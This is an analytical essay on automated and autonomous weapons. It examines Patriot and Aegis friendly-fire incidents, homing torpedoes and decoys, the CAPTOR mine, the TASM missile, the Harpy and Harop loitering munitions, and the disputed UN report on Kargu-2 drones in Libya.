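The Army's investigators found a culture of "trusting the system without question" among Patriot units. Army researchers described "unwarranted and uncritical trust in automation", and the case has become a standard example of automation bias. The Ministry of Defence and the Defense Science Board do not use that term, but both say the Army trained its operators to trust the system. The Ministry's summary adds that the Army trained them to react quickly and engage early.

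This training complicates the diagnosis, because the Army had taught crews the habit for the sensible reason that hesitation in a real missile attack could be fatal. The lieutenant in the Tornado case asked other units about the classification but learned little, and the IFF check seemed to confirm that the target was hostile. Investigators cleared her. Her battery went on to shoot down more Iraqi missiles, and accounted for nearly half of all successful engagements in the war.

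Excessive trust explains even less about White's death. The commander may have been too quick to believe that a ballistic missile was coming, but the crew could not have known that the radars were interfering with each other, and in auto-fire the computer could fire without anyone's approval. The Patriot cases are good evidence that poor training and a lack of other information can make a human check nearly worthless, but weaker evidence that properly trained people with a full picture of the airspace would have accepted the computer's classification.

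John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's three-year review after the incidents, doubted that better training would last. He told Scharre that the Army rates Patriot commanders by how many trained crews they have ready, so a commander who makes the tests harder may look worse. Crews practised in what he called a "sham environment" and came to overestimate their ability.

### The Vincennes: good data, wrong reading

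The worst Aegis accident happened under human control. On 3 July 1988, during the Iran-Iraq war, the cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport used by both civilian and military aircraft. The flight's normal route led towards the ship. The cruiser's crew mistook the airliner for an Iranian F-14 fighter and radioed several warnings, but got no reply. The captain ordered the crew to fire, and all 290 people on board the airliner died.

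The Navy's inquiry, under Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that Aegis had worked correctly. The system's recordings showed that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian identification code. But sailors in the ship's control room reported that it was descending and had sent a military code. The inquiry suggested that stress and the expectation of an attack may have led them to distort what they read. It also recommended changes to the large screens, which did not show altitude, so the crew had to read it from smaller displays during a gun battle.

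Scharre concludes that more automation might have helped, since a system following well-written doctrine should not have fired at a climbing airliner that was identifying itself. He is probably right about the doctrine, but it might not have saved the airliner, because the captain could still have fired by hand, and he believed a fighter was about to attack his ship. A warning that the radar data contradicted the reported descent would have addressed the actual mistake.

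### The Gettysburg shoots at its own carrier's jets

In December 2024 the Aegis cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman and its escorts in the Red Sea. On the 21st the carrier's aircraft attacked the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen. The Houthis responded sooner than the Americans expected. The War Zone's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* reports that the ships shot down two cruise missiles and two attack drones. The Gettysburg's crew therefore had good reason to expect more.

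Several sources of information failed at about the same time. Link 16, the radio network through which ships and aircraft share their positions, was down for about three hours that evening. The cruiser's IFF equipment had been failing on and off for weeks. The Washington Times (2025) reported that a new shift then took over the control room without knowing about the IFF fault. The fullest public account, The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, adds that the cruiser had reduced its radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and that the radar aircraft overhead was having trouble with its radar.

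People on the Gettysburg believed all the carrier's aircraft had landed. Two F/A-18s still returning appeared as "unknown", and the crew took them for cruise missiles. The cruiser fired one missile at each jet within about a minute. The two airmen in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind its target.

Marine Corps Times (2025) reports that the cruiser had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it. A voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the watch officer on the carrier group's staff gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. The War Zone mentions other calls to cease fire, which people either ignored or didn't hear. After the first launch, there was about a minute to prevent the second. Aegis crews can destroy their own missiles in flight, but they first have to realise that the target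 is wrong.

The investigators held the captain responsible and found that his decision to fire was wrong, given all the information available to him. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their judgement that it was not "prudent". They also described how little the ships had worked together. The Gettysburg had been with the carrier group for only seven of the previous 45 days and took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis.

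U.S. Fleet Forces Command's public summary, *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), lists three causes: a lack of joint training, of cohesion in the group, and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser, meaning that nobody challenged the mistake strongly enough. It doesn't mention software. But according to The War Zone, a Navy officer told reporters that the IFF problem existed "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg, and another said that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million correcting faults in Aegis. A software fault that many ships share can mislead all of them, and so could a hostile intrusion into the same code.

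The investigators also blamed a "false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Like the staff who expected Maven to warn them at Minab, people on the cruiser relied on information that the system did not supply. They expected friendly aircraft to show up as friendly, so any aircraft not marked that way looked like an enemy.

Neither the Navy's summary nor The War Zone's account specifies which Aegis setting was on. The blame placed on the captain and the repeated references to his decision suggest that a person ordered the shots. If so, the Gettysburg was operating as a semi-autonomous weapon, and having a person in the loop did not protect the jets.

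### Does the Aegis record show that such weapons can be safe?

Scharre used Aegis as his main example of a dangerous automated weapon that people can run with few accidents. When he wrote in 2018, nearly thirty years had passed without another disaster like the Vincennes. He credited the way the Navy uses the system, with captains approving their own doctrine and testing it on site, and crews turning off the firing key as soon as they can. Galluch had eighteen years of experience and had served on three other Aegis ships before he commanded one. Hawley agreed that Navy crews had an advantage over Patriot crews, because they use their system every day at sea and learn from the results.

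Scharre thought that good procedures could make accidents rare but never impossible, and he limited his claim about Aegis to peacetime. He doubted that the same procedures would work for fully autonomous weapons in war, because crews cannot practise under real wartime conditions and an enemy will look for weaknesses.

Even the limited claim has less evidence behind it than thirty years would suggest. Galluch said he was comfortable sailing for months without any doctrine active, and a ship cannot fire automatically at an airliner while its automatic modes are off. The peacetime record is therefore mainly evidence that the Navy was careful about when to switch those modes on. It is much weaker evidence of how well the modes choose targets.

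The fighting in the Red Sea was a better test of the crews, though not necessarily of the automatic modes. More than thirty American surface warships took part, and Marine Corps Times cites a Navy chart showing over 200 Houthi attempts to attack the Navy. If ships fired back in half of those cases, the two shots at the F/A-18s were about 2 per cent of all engagements, compared with 18 per cent for Patriot in 2003. The estimate is rough because the number of times the ships fired isn't public. Most ships also faced far fewer friendly aircraft than the Patriots did, but the difference still suggests that Aegis crews did considerably better.

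But on the Gettysburg the practices that Scharre admired had broken down. The ship had little recent experience with the aircraft it was protecting. Sailors knew about faults in the IFF system but did not report them properly up the chain of command. When the captain misjudged the situation, his team could not correct him. High reliability depends on constant practice and maintenance, and a navy can lose it within weeks when a war separates its ships. Scharre was right to doubt that a peacetime safety record would hold in war. He was most worried about fully autonomous weapons, but on the Gettysburg the failure happened with a person apparently making the decision.

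The accidents also don't show whether, in general, a computer or a person should decide to fire. On the Vincennes the data were right and people misread them, so a rule applied by software might have done better. On the Gettysburg the data that should have identified the jets were missing, and Auto-Special could have made the same mistake faster if the jets' speed and altitude had fitted its doctrine for cruise missiles. In White's case the computer fired at a missile that probably did not exist. An automatic mode can correct for a crew's panic and overload, but it has no protection against bad data unless someone has built in a separate check.

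### Guns against drones

An attacker trying to overwhelm a defence can send dozens of drones for the price of one modern interceptor missile, so armed forces are looking for cheaper ways to shoot them down. Ukraine uses interceptor drones, and several armies have gone back to guns. In 2026 the US Marine Corps chose Bullfrog, a gun turret from the Texan company Allen Control Systems. It carries an ordinary machine gun and uses cameras and image-recognition software to find a drone, follow it and aim. The company has offered it with a person approving the shot, but has said it could also fire without approval. The same hardware would then be a supervised autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one.

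Bullfrog would work in harder conditions than Phalanx. A fast object flying straight at a warship is rarely harmless, so Phalanx can go by speed and direction. Small drones are slower, and both sides may fly the same commercial models, so an accurate picture of a drone may not show whose it is. Bullets that miss may land among civilians. The guns also won't each have an experienced captain to write their rules and a trained team to question them. Units that buy dozens of these guns will probably resemble the Patriot crews of 2003 more than Galluch's crew.

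Scharre's count of at least 30 countries with supervised autonomous defences dates from 2018 and is now too low. Romania, Sweden and Ukraine have since received Patriot batteries, which brings the total to at least 33 if none of them was already on his list. Cheap gun turrets will probably add more countries. The count covers countries that own a system with an automatic mode, but armed forces rarely disclose how often they use that mode.

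## The Harpy and its forerunners: weapons that search an area for a type of target

Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot stay with the ships, bases or troops they defend and shoot at what comes towards them. The Harpy, Israel's radar-hunting drone of the late 1980s, flies off to look for targets and can cover about 500 kilometres. This takes little sophistication, because a working radar sends out strong radio pulses that are easy to pick up and recognise. Scharre generalises from such cases: "It is freedom, not intelligence, that defines an autonomous weapon." He means freedom to search, which depends on how long a weapon can look for a target and over how large an area.

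### Torpedoes that steered by sound

The German homing torpedoes of 1943 had very little of this freedom. The first, the T4 Falke, steered towards noise in the water. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, it ran at 20 knots, fast enough to catch merchant ships. Germany soon replaced it with the T5 Zaunkönig, a faster torpedo to attack the warships that escorted convoys. The T5's target profile was a sound of around 24.5 kilohertz, which an escort's propellers made at speeds of 10 to 18 knots.

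The submarine's commander picked a ship before he fired, but the torpedo could turn towards any propeller that fitted the profile. It ran for up to 5,700 metres, or about seven and a half minutes, and could detect a ship moving at 15 knots from roughly 450 metres away. Its seeker was off for the first 400 metres, so it could search a strip at most 900 metres wide and 5.3 kilometres long, which is less than 5 square kilometres. Because this area was small and the commander had usually just seen which ships were there, the T5 is a homing munition, although it might hit a different ship from the one he had aimed at.

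The torpedo might also hit the submarine that had fired it. Scharre writes that two submarines sank in this way, U-972 in December 1943 and U-377 in January 1944, but neither case is established. U-972 disappeared in the North Atlantic, and nobody knows why. U-377's last report, on 15 January, was that it had fired homing torpedoes at a group of ships. German headquarters received garbled emergency messages at around that time, and for decades historians generally accepted that one of the submarine's own torpedoes had sunk it. More recent research suggests that two British warships, HMS Wanderer and HMS Glenarm, sank it with depth charges on 17 January. U-305, which Scharre doesn't mention, was probably sunk by its own torpedo on 16 January.

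The danger was real even if Scharre's two examples are doubtful. Another submarine, U-862, had to dive quickly to escape a torpedo that had circled back. The submarine command ordered crews to dive to 60 metres and keep completely silent after firing a homing torpedo. The designers had probably foreseen the problem, because by Scharre's own description the Falke already had the 400-metre delay that he presents as a response to the two losses.

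### The Foxer decoy

The Allies answered the T5 with the Foxer, a noise-maker that a ship towed several hundred metres behind it. The Foxer was much louder than the ship's propellers, so the torpedo steered towards it and circled until its battery ran down. American researchers had begun work on countermeasures long before the Germans used a homing torpedo. The T5 first succeeded in combat in September 1943, and by the end of that month all transatlantic escorts carried the American version of the Foxer.

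The Foxer decoy interfered with the ship's own sonar and made the convoy easier for other German submarines to hear. The Germans developed an improved torpedo, the T11, which NavWeaps describes as less influenced by the decoy. Germany surrendered before using the T11 in combat, although Scharre gives the impression that it arrived soon after the decoy.

German commanders thought the T5 was doing much better than it was. The submarine command's war diary, in U-boat Archive's *F.d.U./B.d.U.'S War Log*, records 40 hits from 71 shots up to 1 December 1943, or 56 per cent. But after the convoy battle in late September, commanders claimed to have sunk twelve escorts but had actually sunk three. Crews that dived after firing could hear an explosion but not see what had exploded. According to NavWeaps, Germany used 640 T5s over the whole war and sank 77 ships with them, about one for every eight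 torpedoes.

The Foxer did not cause all the misses. Even the diary's optimistic tally includes nine outright failures, five of them torpedoes that started running inside their tubes. But a target profile that consists of one kind of noise is easy to imitate, and the Allies could imitate it without access to the torpedo. Decoys against modern sensors also work by imitating what the sensor is built to detect.

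### Mines and the CAPTOR

Scharre does not count a mine as an autonomous weapon, because it stays where it is until a person, vehicle or ship sets it off. This does not make it safer, because it can remain active for years. The soldiers who lay a mine may know who is likely to cross a field that week, but not who will cross it in ten years. According to one estimate from the mid-1990s, there were more than 110 million landmines in the ground, in 68 countries. Many of the people they have killed were children. The Ottawa Treaty of 1997 bans antipersonnel mines for the states that have joined it, but permits mines against tanks and ships.

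The American Mk 60 CAPTOR sat moored to the seabed like a mine, then released a torpedo that homed in on the target. A ship has to pass over an ordinary mine to set it off, but the CAPTOR had a published range of 8,000 yards, or about 7.3 kilometres, so a single one could threaten a circle of some 170 square kilometres.

The crew that laid a CAPTOR chose the place and the kind of target, but the weapon chose the particular vessel, perhaps months later. It therefore fits the general definition of an autonomous weapon, though the Pentagon's directive excludes mines. The United States has retired the CAPTOR. Scharre wrote in 2018 that Russia and China still used a similar weapon, the Russian PMK-2.

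### The Sensor Fuzed Weapon

The Sensor Fuzed Weapon, an American bomb for attacking columns of tanks, is harder to classify. An aircraft releases a canister, which glides towards the target area and opens to drop ten smaller munitions. Each munition descends by parachute, sheds it at a set height, and fires rockets that make it climb and spin. The spin throws out four discs shaped like hockey pucks. Each disc carries a laser and an infrared sensor, and when it detects a vehicle below, it fires a metal slug through the roof, where armour is thinnest.

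One bomb scatters forty discs over several acres, and no person decides which vehicle each disc will hit. If selecting means picking the individual object, the discs select the targets. Scharre nevertheless places the weapon close to homing munitions and compares it to a salvo of forty. Each disc can search for only a few seconds, so the pilot must already know that there are tanks at that spot. The phrase "specific target groups" in the American definition of a semi-autonomous weapon fits this case well.

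Scharre's reading is reasonable, but it relies heavily on the pilot being right about the whole group. He describes the discs as reacting to vehicles, and nothing in his description suggests they could avoid hitting a bus caught between two tanks. The short search time limits how many vehicles can enter the area unnoticed after the pilot has looked, but it doesn't protect a civilian vehicle that was already there.

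### The Tomahawk that officers did not want to fire

From 1982 to 1994, the US Navy had a missile that could search for ships, the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile (TASM). A ship or submarine fired it over the horizon towards the place where the crew believed a Soviet warship was. There the missile flew a search pattern and looked for the radar signals of Soviet ships. If it identified a target as a Soviet ship, it attacked. Scharre calls TASM the first operational fully autonomous weapon, but that is true only if CAPTOR doesn't count as one, since by his own dates CAPTOR was in service throughout the 1980s.

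The missile had to search because its target kept moving. TASM could fly farther than the sensors of the ship that launched it could reach, so the first sighting had to come from a helicopter or a patrol aircraft. A warship at 30 knots travels 15 nautical miles in 30 minutes. If nobody is watching it and nobody knows its course, it can then be anywhere in a circle with that radius, and the area of the circle is:

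π × 15² ≈ 707 square nautical miles

That is about 2,400 square kilometres, nearly the size of Luxembourg and about 500 times the strip a T5 could sweep. Half an hour is a realistic delay. A modern Tomahawk takes that long to fly 440 kilometres at its top speed of about 880 kilometres an hour, and the crew also needs time before launch to receive the sighting and prepare the missile.

The area grows with the square of the delay, and the number of other ships inside the circle grows with it. The last column of this table assumes, purely for illustration, one merchant ship for every 100 square nautical miles:

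| Time since the last sighting | Radius (nautical miles) | Area (square nautical miles) | Merchant ships inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7.5 | 177 | About 2 |
| 30 minutes | 15 | 707 | About 7 |
| 60 minutes | 30 | 2,827 | About 28 |

With seven merchant ships and one warship in the circle, a missile that attacked whichever ship it met first would have about one chance in eight of hitting the warship. TASM should have done better, since it searched for particular radar signals, but it could not reliably distinguish an enemy warship from a merchant ship in its path.

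Bryan McGrath, a retired naval officer who trained on the missile in the 1980s, told Scharre that TASM was "a weapon we just didn't want to fire". Officers did not trust that their information about ships in the area would stay accurate while the missile was in flight. In an all-out war with the Soviet Navy, they might have accepted the risk to merchant ships. In a smaller conflict, a captain was unlikely to get permission to fire. McGrath also objected that missiles are expensive, a ship carries only a few, and one that finds no target is wasted. The Navy never fired TASM in combat.

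Designers have dealt with the same problem by restricting the missile's autonomy. The Harpoon, another American anti-ship missile, has a mode in which it flies a zigzag course past other ships with its seeker off, and turns the seeker on only at a place the crew has chosen. McGrath wanted a radio link more than autonomy, so that someone could send the missile information about the target during the flight. Later land-attack Tomahawks have a satellite link that lets operators redirect them in flight. But an enemy may be able to jam a link, and the missile then has to operate on its own.

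### How a Harpy finds a radar

An anti-aircraft battery's radar is a good target for a weapon that can wait, because the crew must turn it on to find aircraft, and while it is on, a missile can follow its signal back to the source. Soviet designers responded to the first missiles that did this by putting batteries on vehicles and having crews switch their radars on only occasionally. In 1982 Israel got around this by flying drones and decoys over areas where it suspected there were batteries. When the crews switched on their radars to deal with them, Israel attacked the radars with missiles.

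The Harpy is a single expendable aircraft that both waits for a target and attacks it. Before launch, its crew gives it an area to search and the types of radar it may attack. It then flies there and circles. Its seeker is passive, meaning that it only receives signals, so it cannot reveal the drone's position.

Radars differ in the frequency they use, the length of their pulses and the interval between pulses. The Harpy's processor compares the signals it receives with those of the emitter types in its library. If one matches, the drone turns towards the source and dives, keeping the signal straight ahead until it reaches the antenna, where it explodes. It can do this without measuring its distance from the radar. If nothing matches, it keeps circling for as long as its fuel lasts.

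The commander who orders a Harpy launch has decided to destroy radars of certain types, in a certain area, during the next few hours. He doesn't know which radar the drone will hit, or whether there is one in the area, and he can't stop the attack once the drone is on its way.

### Four and a half minutes against two and a half hours

Scharre compares the Harpy with HARM, an American missile that also homes in on radars. The figures are his:

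| | HARM | Harpy |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of weapon | Homing missile | Loitering munition |
| Target | Radars | Radars |
| Time to search | About 4.5 minutes | 2.5 hours |
| Distance | More than 90 km | 500 km |
| Scharre's classification | Semi-autonomous | Fully autonomous |

HARM's flight time of 4.5 minutes is 90 kilometres divided by a speed of 1,200 kilometres an hour. The Harpy's 150 minutes are about 33 times as long. Because HARM cannot circle, a pilot who fires it without knowing of a radar will almost certainly waste it, whereas the Harpy's crew does not need to know of one. Both weapons react to the same kind of signal, and the comparison does not depend on one being more intelligent than the other.

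The Harpy can stay in the air 33 times as long as HARM, but it flies at only about 200 kilometres an hour, so it covers between five and six times the distance. If both seekers could detect a radar equally far to either side, the Harpy would search less than six times as much ground. Its main advantage is that it can wait. A radar crew that notices a HARM launch can switch off for five minutes and then carry on, but to outlast a Harpy it would have to stay off the air for two and a half hours. The battery could hardly protect anything during that time, so the drone would have done much of its job without exploding.

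The comparison supports Scharre's rule, but the rule needs qualifying. Time and area matter because of what the weapon may encounter in them. A Harpy over a desert where the crew knows of exactly one radar is almost a homing munition, while a TASM in a busy shipping lane could attack the wrong ship within a minute. A better measure of autonomy would be how many objects matching the target profile could come within the weapon's reach before it attacks, and how many of those the crew knows about. By that measure, the Sensor Fuzed Weapon's autonomy also depends on how much the pilot knows about the column.

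HARM's classification also depends partly on its price. The missile's design allows a pilot to fire one towards a suspected battery in the hope that a radar will come on. If one does, the missile finds a target that nobody knew was there, much as a Harpy would. Scharre calls HARM semi-autonomous because using it this way would usually waste an expensive missile. If the missiles were cheaper, this would be less wasteful, and the same design could serve as an autonomous weapon.

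### What a radar signal does not reveal

Limiting the target profile to radar signals helps protect civilians. Houses, cars and people don't emit the pulses of an air-defence radar, so they give the Harpy no signal to steer towards. Airports, weather services and merchant ships also use radar, but their signals generally differ from those of military sets, and the crew can leave them out of the library. Such a simple sensor works this well for few other classes of target. In the same period the United States worked on LOCAAS, a small loitering munition meant to find tanks, which are much harder to recognise because they don't emit anything comparable, but it cancelled the project before any unit received the weapon.

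The protection does not extend to anything near the target. If an army parks a mobile radar beside a hospital, the radar emits the same signal as it would in an empty field. The Harpy's seeker cannot detect the hospital, so the drone cannot choose a different angle or wait until the radar moves. A person watching through a camera could see the hospital and might call off the attack, but with the Harpy, nobody is in a position to do so.

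If a radar stays put, a commander can reduce this risk by studying the area before launch and keeping the drone away from towns. But a mobile radar can pack up, drive away and switch on again somewhere else while the Harpy is still in the air, just as TASM's target could sail out of the area where someone had seen it. After an hour at 40 kilometres an hour, the radar could be anywhere within 40 kilometres of where it started, an area of about 5,000 square kilometres. Nobody can check all of that area for hospitals and then rely on the result for the rest of the flight.

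A radar's signal doesn't show who owns it. China, India and Turkey, three of the five countries that Scharre lists as Harpy buyers, have also bought the Russian S-400 air-defence system. If one of them added the S-400's radar signal to its Harpy's target library, the drone could not distinguish an enemy's S-400 radar from a neutral country's or its own side's. The crew's only safeguard would be to keep the search area away from friendly batteries, and a navigation error or a false navigation signal would remove it.

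The Harpy also cannot detect that the radar's crew has surrendered, that a ceasefire has begun during the flight, or that an officer has learned the battery is out of missiles and no longer worth attacking. Its seeker works in fog and darkness, when a camera might see very little, so a radar profile is more reliable in some conditions, but it identifies only the kind of emitter. The duty to verify a target, which Sari applies to the particular object, requires information that the Harpy cannot gather after launch.

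### The Harop and its operator

Besides China, India and Turkey, Scharre names Chile and South Korea as buyers. China reportedly also reverse-engineered the Harpy and built its own version.

The Harpy's maker, Israel Aerospace Industries, later developed the Harop, also known as Harpy 2. Its camera and radio link let an operator look at a possible target, choose it, and direct the attack or call it off. According to published figures, it can fly for six hours, more than twice as long as the Harpy, and carries a 23-kilogram warhead. The Harop is semi-autonomous when the operator picks the target, even though it can search for longer than the Harpy. Search time therefore matters to a weapon's autonomy only when the weapon itself selects what to attack.

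The Harop's operator can prevent a bad attack, but also makes it possible to attack many more kinds of target. In 2016, during fighting over Nagorno-Karabakh, a region that Armenia and Azerbaijan both claimed, a Harop hit a bus carrying Armenian soldiers. A Harpy could not have targeted that bus or any other, because buses give off no radar signal. The Harop's operator has to judge from video whether a bus is carrying soldiers or schoolchildren.

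The Mini Harpy has both a camera and a seeker for radar signals, so an inspector could not tell from the hardware alone how its owner meant to use it. After an attack, the wreckage of a radar does not show whether a person or the seeker selected it as the target. Only the settings, the orders or a recording of the flight would show that, and armed forces seldom publish them.

### More than one in use

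Scharre wrote in 2018 that only one fully autonomous loitering munition, the Harpy, was in use. That was already doubtful, because he also reported a Chinese version. The PMK-2 torpedo mine was another weapon of much the same kind, if his comparison between torpedo mines and loitering munitions holds. His statement is now clearly out of date, because the Mini Harpy and drones that recognise targets in camera images have since appeared.

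He was right that such weapons were rare given how long the technology had existed. It dated from the 1980s, but armed forces bought large numbers of homing missiles and few weapons that could search for targets on their own. Drawing largely on McGrath's experience with TASM, he attributed this to the risk of hitting the wrong target and the waste of an expensive missile that finds nothing. He expected reusable drones to weaken the argument about waste, because a drone that finds no target can fly home and search again later.

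Cheap drones also weaken the case for holding back a weapon because it may find nothing. Ukrainian soldiers said in 2023 that they had destroyed a Russian Tor air-defence system with a small explosive drone of the kind hobbyists race. A Tor costs about $24 million, enough to buy 14,000 such drones at roughly $1,700 each. Losing nearly 600 of them would cost an army as much as one $1 million missile, so a commander has little reason to hold one back.

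A lower price does not reduce the risk of hitting the wrong target, so a weapon's ability to recognise targets still matters. TASM could search on its own, but it stayed in its launchers because officers did not trust it to recognise a warship. The Harpy found buyers because radars are easy to recognise. Better recognition makes commanders more willing to let a weapon search on its own.

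## The Kargu-2 in Libya: a disputed first attack on people

The Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone with four rotors, looks for targets with a camera. Unlike the Harpy's radar seeker, a camera with image-recognition software can in principle pick out a person. In May and June 2021, news outlets around the world reported that Kargu-2 drones had attacked retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 with no person in control. The claim comes from a short passage in a UN report, and the passage does not establish it. If the attack did happen that way, it was probably the first known attack on people by a weapon that used machine learning to find them.

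### What the UN panel wrote

In early 2020, Turkey was helping Libya's Government of National Accord, based in Tripoli, fight the forces of Khalifa Haftar, a commander from the east. The Tripoli government announced an offensive on 27 March. The UN Panel of Experts on Libya, which investigates violations of the Security Council's arms embargo on the country, describes what followed in its *Final report of the Panel of Experts on Libya* (2021). The panel writes that armed drones "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2", along with other loitering munitions, "hunted down and remotely engaged" Haftar's supply convoys and retreating troops. STM, a Turkish state-owned company, makes the Kargu-2. The panel adds that the autonomous weapons were "programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity between the operator and the munition", and calls this a true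 "fire, forget and find" capability.

The armed drones in that passage are larger aircraft, such as the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, which people fly by remote control. The word "or" makes it unclear which kind of weapon carried out a given attack. In its next paragraph, the panel writes that both kinds harassed the retreating troops, but it does not say whether operators chose the autonomous weapons' targets. "Remotely engaged" fits a distant pilot better than a drone acting alone. The remark about programming describes only what the weapons could do, and a drone that can work without a radio link may still have one, with an operator watching the video and choosing the target.

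An attack without a link is not necessarily autonomous. Many drones have terminal guidance, which is onboard steering for the last part of an attack. The operator picks a vehicle on the screen, and the drone locks onto it and continues the attack even if the link fails. This is "fire and forget", and a drone used this way is a homing munition. The case for an autonomous attack therefore depends heavily on the word "find", which is the only word that suggests the drones searched for targets nobody had picked.

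The panel may also have had weapons other than the Kargu-2 in mind. Its list of weapons delivered to the Tripoli side includes a Harpy, which it identified on 6 April 2020. A Harpy searches for targets without a link to an operator, so the panel's remark about programming could be true of the Harpy even if operators flew every Kargu-2 by hand. The Harpy could have attacked the radars of Haftar's Pantsir air-defence vehicles.

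The passage gives no place or date for any attack by a Kargu-2, and no number of drones or victims. In context, the "significant casualties" in the panel's next paragraph refer to the Pantsirs. The panel writes that "these" suffered casualties even in a "passive electro-optical role", meaning that their crews were aiming by camera with the radar off. James Vincent of The Verge, in an article reprinted in Rešlová's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, took the phrase to mean Haftar's troops. Some of the Pantsir crews may have died, but the panel credits armed drones and autonomous weapons jointly with defeating the Pantsirs, and does not state in the passage that an autonomous weapon killed anyone.

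### What the panel had to go on

The panel gives one list of sources for its whole account of how illegal arms changed the war: confidential military sources, reports from the UN mission in Libya, two published analyses, its own continuing work and social media commentary. It does not specify which of these supports the remark about programming. The panel says it identified the Kargu-2 on 27 May 2020, two months after the offensive began, and names Turkey as the supplier. According to Live Science's *AI drone may have 'hunted down' and killed soldiers in Libya*, the remains of one were found in Libya.

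The panel complained that Turkey either did not answer its questions about arms supplies or left out the details. Haftar's liaison officer did not reply to the panel's letters. The pandemic restricted travel, and the panel went to Libya only in late November 2020, months after the fighting around Tripoli had ended.

Before blaming anyone for an attack on civilians, the panel required at least three kinds of evidence, such as eyewitnesses, photographs of fragments and another organisation's inquiry. The Kargu-2 passage does not indicate that the panel applied this test there. It had little reason to, because the passage concerns fighting between armed forces, and sending the drone to Libya broke the embargo whichever mode its users chose. The panel also kept evidence in secure UN archives if publishing it could endanger sources, so it may have known more than it published.

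### How the claim grew

The report is dated 8 March 2021, but it attracted little attention until late May. *Libya’s UAV Strike Should Galvanize Efforts to Do Something About Autonomous Weapons*, a commentary from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, credits Zachary Kallenborn, an American weapons researcher, and David Hambling, a journalist, with reporting the story first. Kallenborn was careful to say only that the case would be a historic first "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack" (quoted in Connecticut Public, 2021).

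Later accounts often dropped the "if". Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) opened by stating that a drone able to choose its own targets had attacked soldiers, and only then added "if confirmed". It also cut "remotely" from the panel's phrase, quoting it as "hunted down and ... engaged". CNET's quotation, as extracted in Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own*, omitted the armed drones and the word "or", so the autonomous weapons became the only attackers. A column in Bangladesh's The Daily Star, *New era of robot war may be underway unnoticed*, attributed the words "autonomous mode" to the UN report, although they do not occur in the passage.

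*Un drone suicide autonome a-t-il tué de sa propre initiative en Libye*, an article on the French military site Theatrum Belli, claims the UN affirmed that an autonomous drone killed someone on 27 March 2020. The offensive was announced that day, but the panel places the attacks some time later. Haftar's forces did not leave the outskirts of Tripoli until early June, so even the usual date of March 2020 is a guess.

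Some reporters made clear that casualties were unconfirmed. The New York Times' *A.I. Drone May Have Acted on Its Own in Attacking Fighters* (2021) noted that the panel had not mentioned any deaths or injuries from the attack, and the UN declined to comment. Connecticut Public also noted that the report did not explicitly state that the weapon had killed anyone.

### What STM advertised and what it denied

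The Kargu-2 weighs about 7 kilograms, and one soldier can carry and operate it. It can fly for half an hour and has a range of 10 kilometres. STM advertised "machine learning algorithms embedded on the platform" that worked against still or moving targets, and gave vehicles and persons as examples. STM's chief executive at the time, Murat İkinci, also said the drone had face recognition.

These claims do not settle whether the drone can choose a target. Software that recognises a person in a picture can help a drone search for people, but it can also keep the drone pointed at someone an operator has already picked. STM's promotional videos showed the second use, with an operator selecting the target and the drone carrying out the dive. Face recognition would suit an attack on a particular person whose photograph the operator had loaded, but it would be little help against a retreating column,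 because nobody would have pictures of all the soldiers in it.

If the Kargu-2 did search on its own, its target profile would be far less selective than the Harpy's. A circle with a 10-kilometre radius covers about 314 square kilometres. On the edge of Tripoli, it could contain thousands of people, most of them civilians, and all would fit the description "person". Kallenborn told The Verge that image-recognition software might also mistake a child in the street for a soldier.

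After the news reports, STM's new chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, denied that the drone used autonomous technology to attack. EurAsian Times quoted him stressing the role of "a manual operator pressing a button". That would rule out an autonomous attack if the operator presses the button after seeing the particular target. It would rule out very little if the button only starts a search, since a Phalanx crew also has to switch the gun to automatic before it selects its own targets. Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability* also blurred the difference between what the drone can do and what it did in Libya, because its title refers to the drone's capability but its opening concerns its use there.

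The Turkish official İsmail Demir also rejected the claim, saying in TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report* that the Turkish armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order to attack. His point is relevant only if Turkish soldiers were operating the drones. Live Science reported that it was unclear who had deployed them, and Libyan units might not have followed the Turkish procedure.

### How analysts read the passage

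Kallenborn thought the panel's wording "heavily implies" that the drones had used machine learning to attack, but he did not claim to know that they had. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), he reduced the dispute to whether a single Kargu-2 operator chose to use the autonomous mode against people. He assumed it was agreed that the drone had such a mode, but Güleryüz appeared to dispute that.

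Jack McDonald, a war studies lecturer at King's College London, was more sceptical. He accepted that someone could use a Kargu-2 autonomously but saw no proof that anyone had. He added that the battle involved howitzers and long-range missiles, which makes it hard to attribute any particular death to a drone. The Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021), a legal analysis, refers to a "possible use" of autonomous weapons.

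Other experts thought the story was hardly news even if true, because the Harpy had been choosing its own targets for decades and landmines explode without anyone deciding that they should. But neither of those weapons searches for people. The Red Cross does not seem to have regarded the Libyan case as established, since in August 2021 it proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and told diplomats that its proposals were in line with current military practice.

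McDonald's reading fits the evidence better. Kargu-2 drones probably reached Libya and may well have attacked Haftar's troops. The panel evidently believed the drones could find targets without a link to an operator, but it did not report that anyone had used them that way. An ordinary attack, with an operator choosing the target, would explain everything else in the passage.

### The same wreck in either mode

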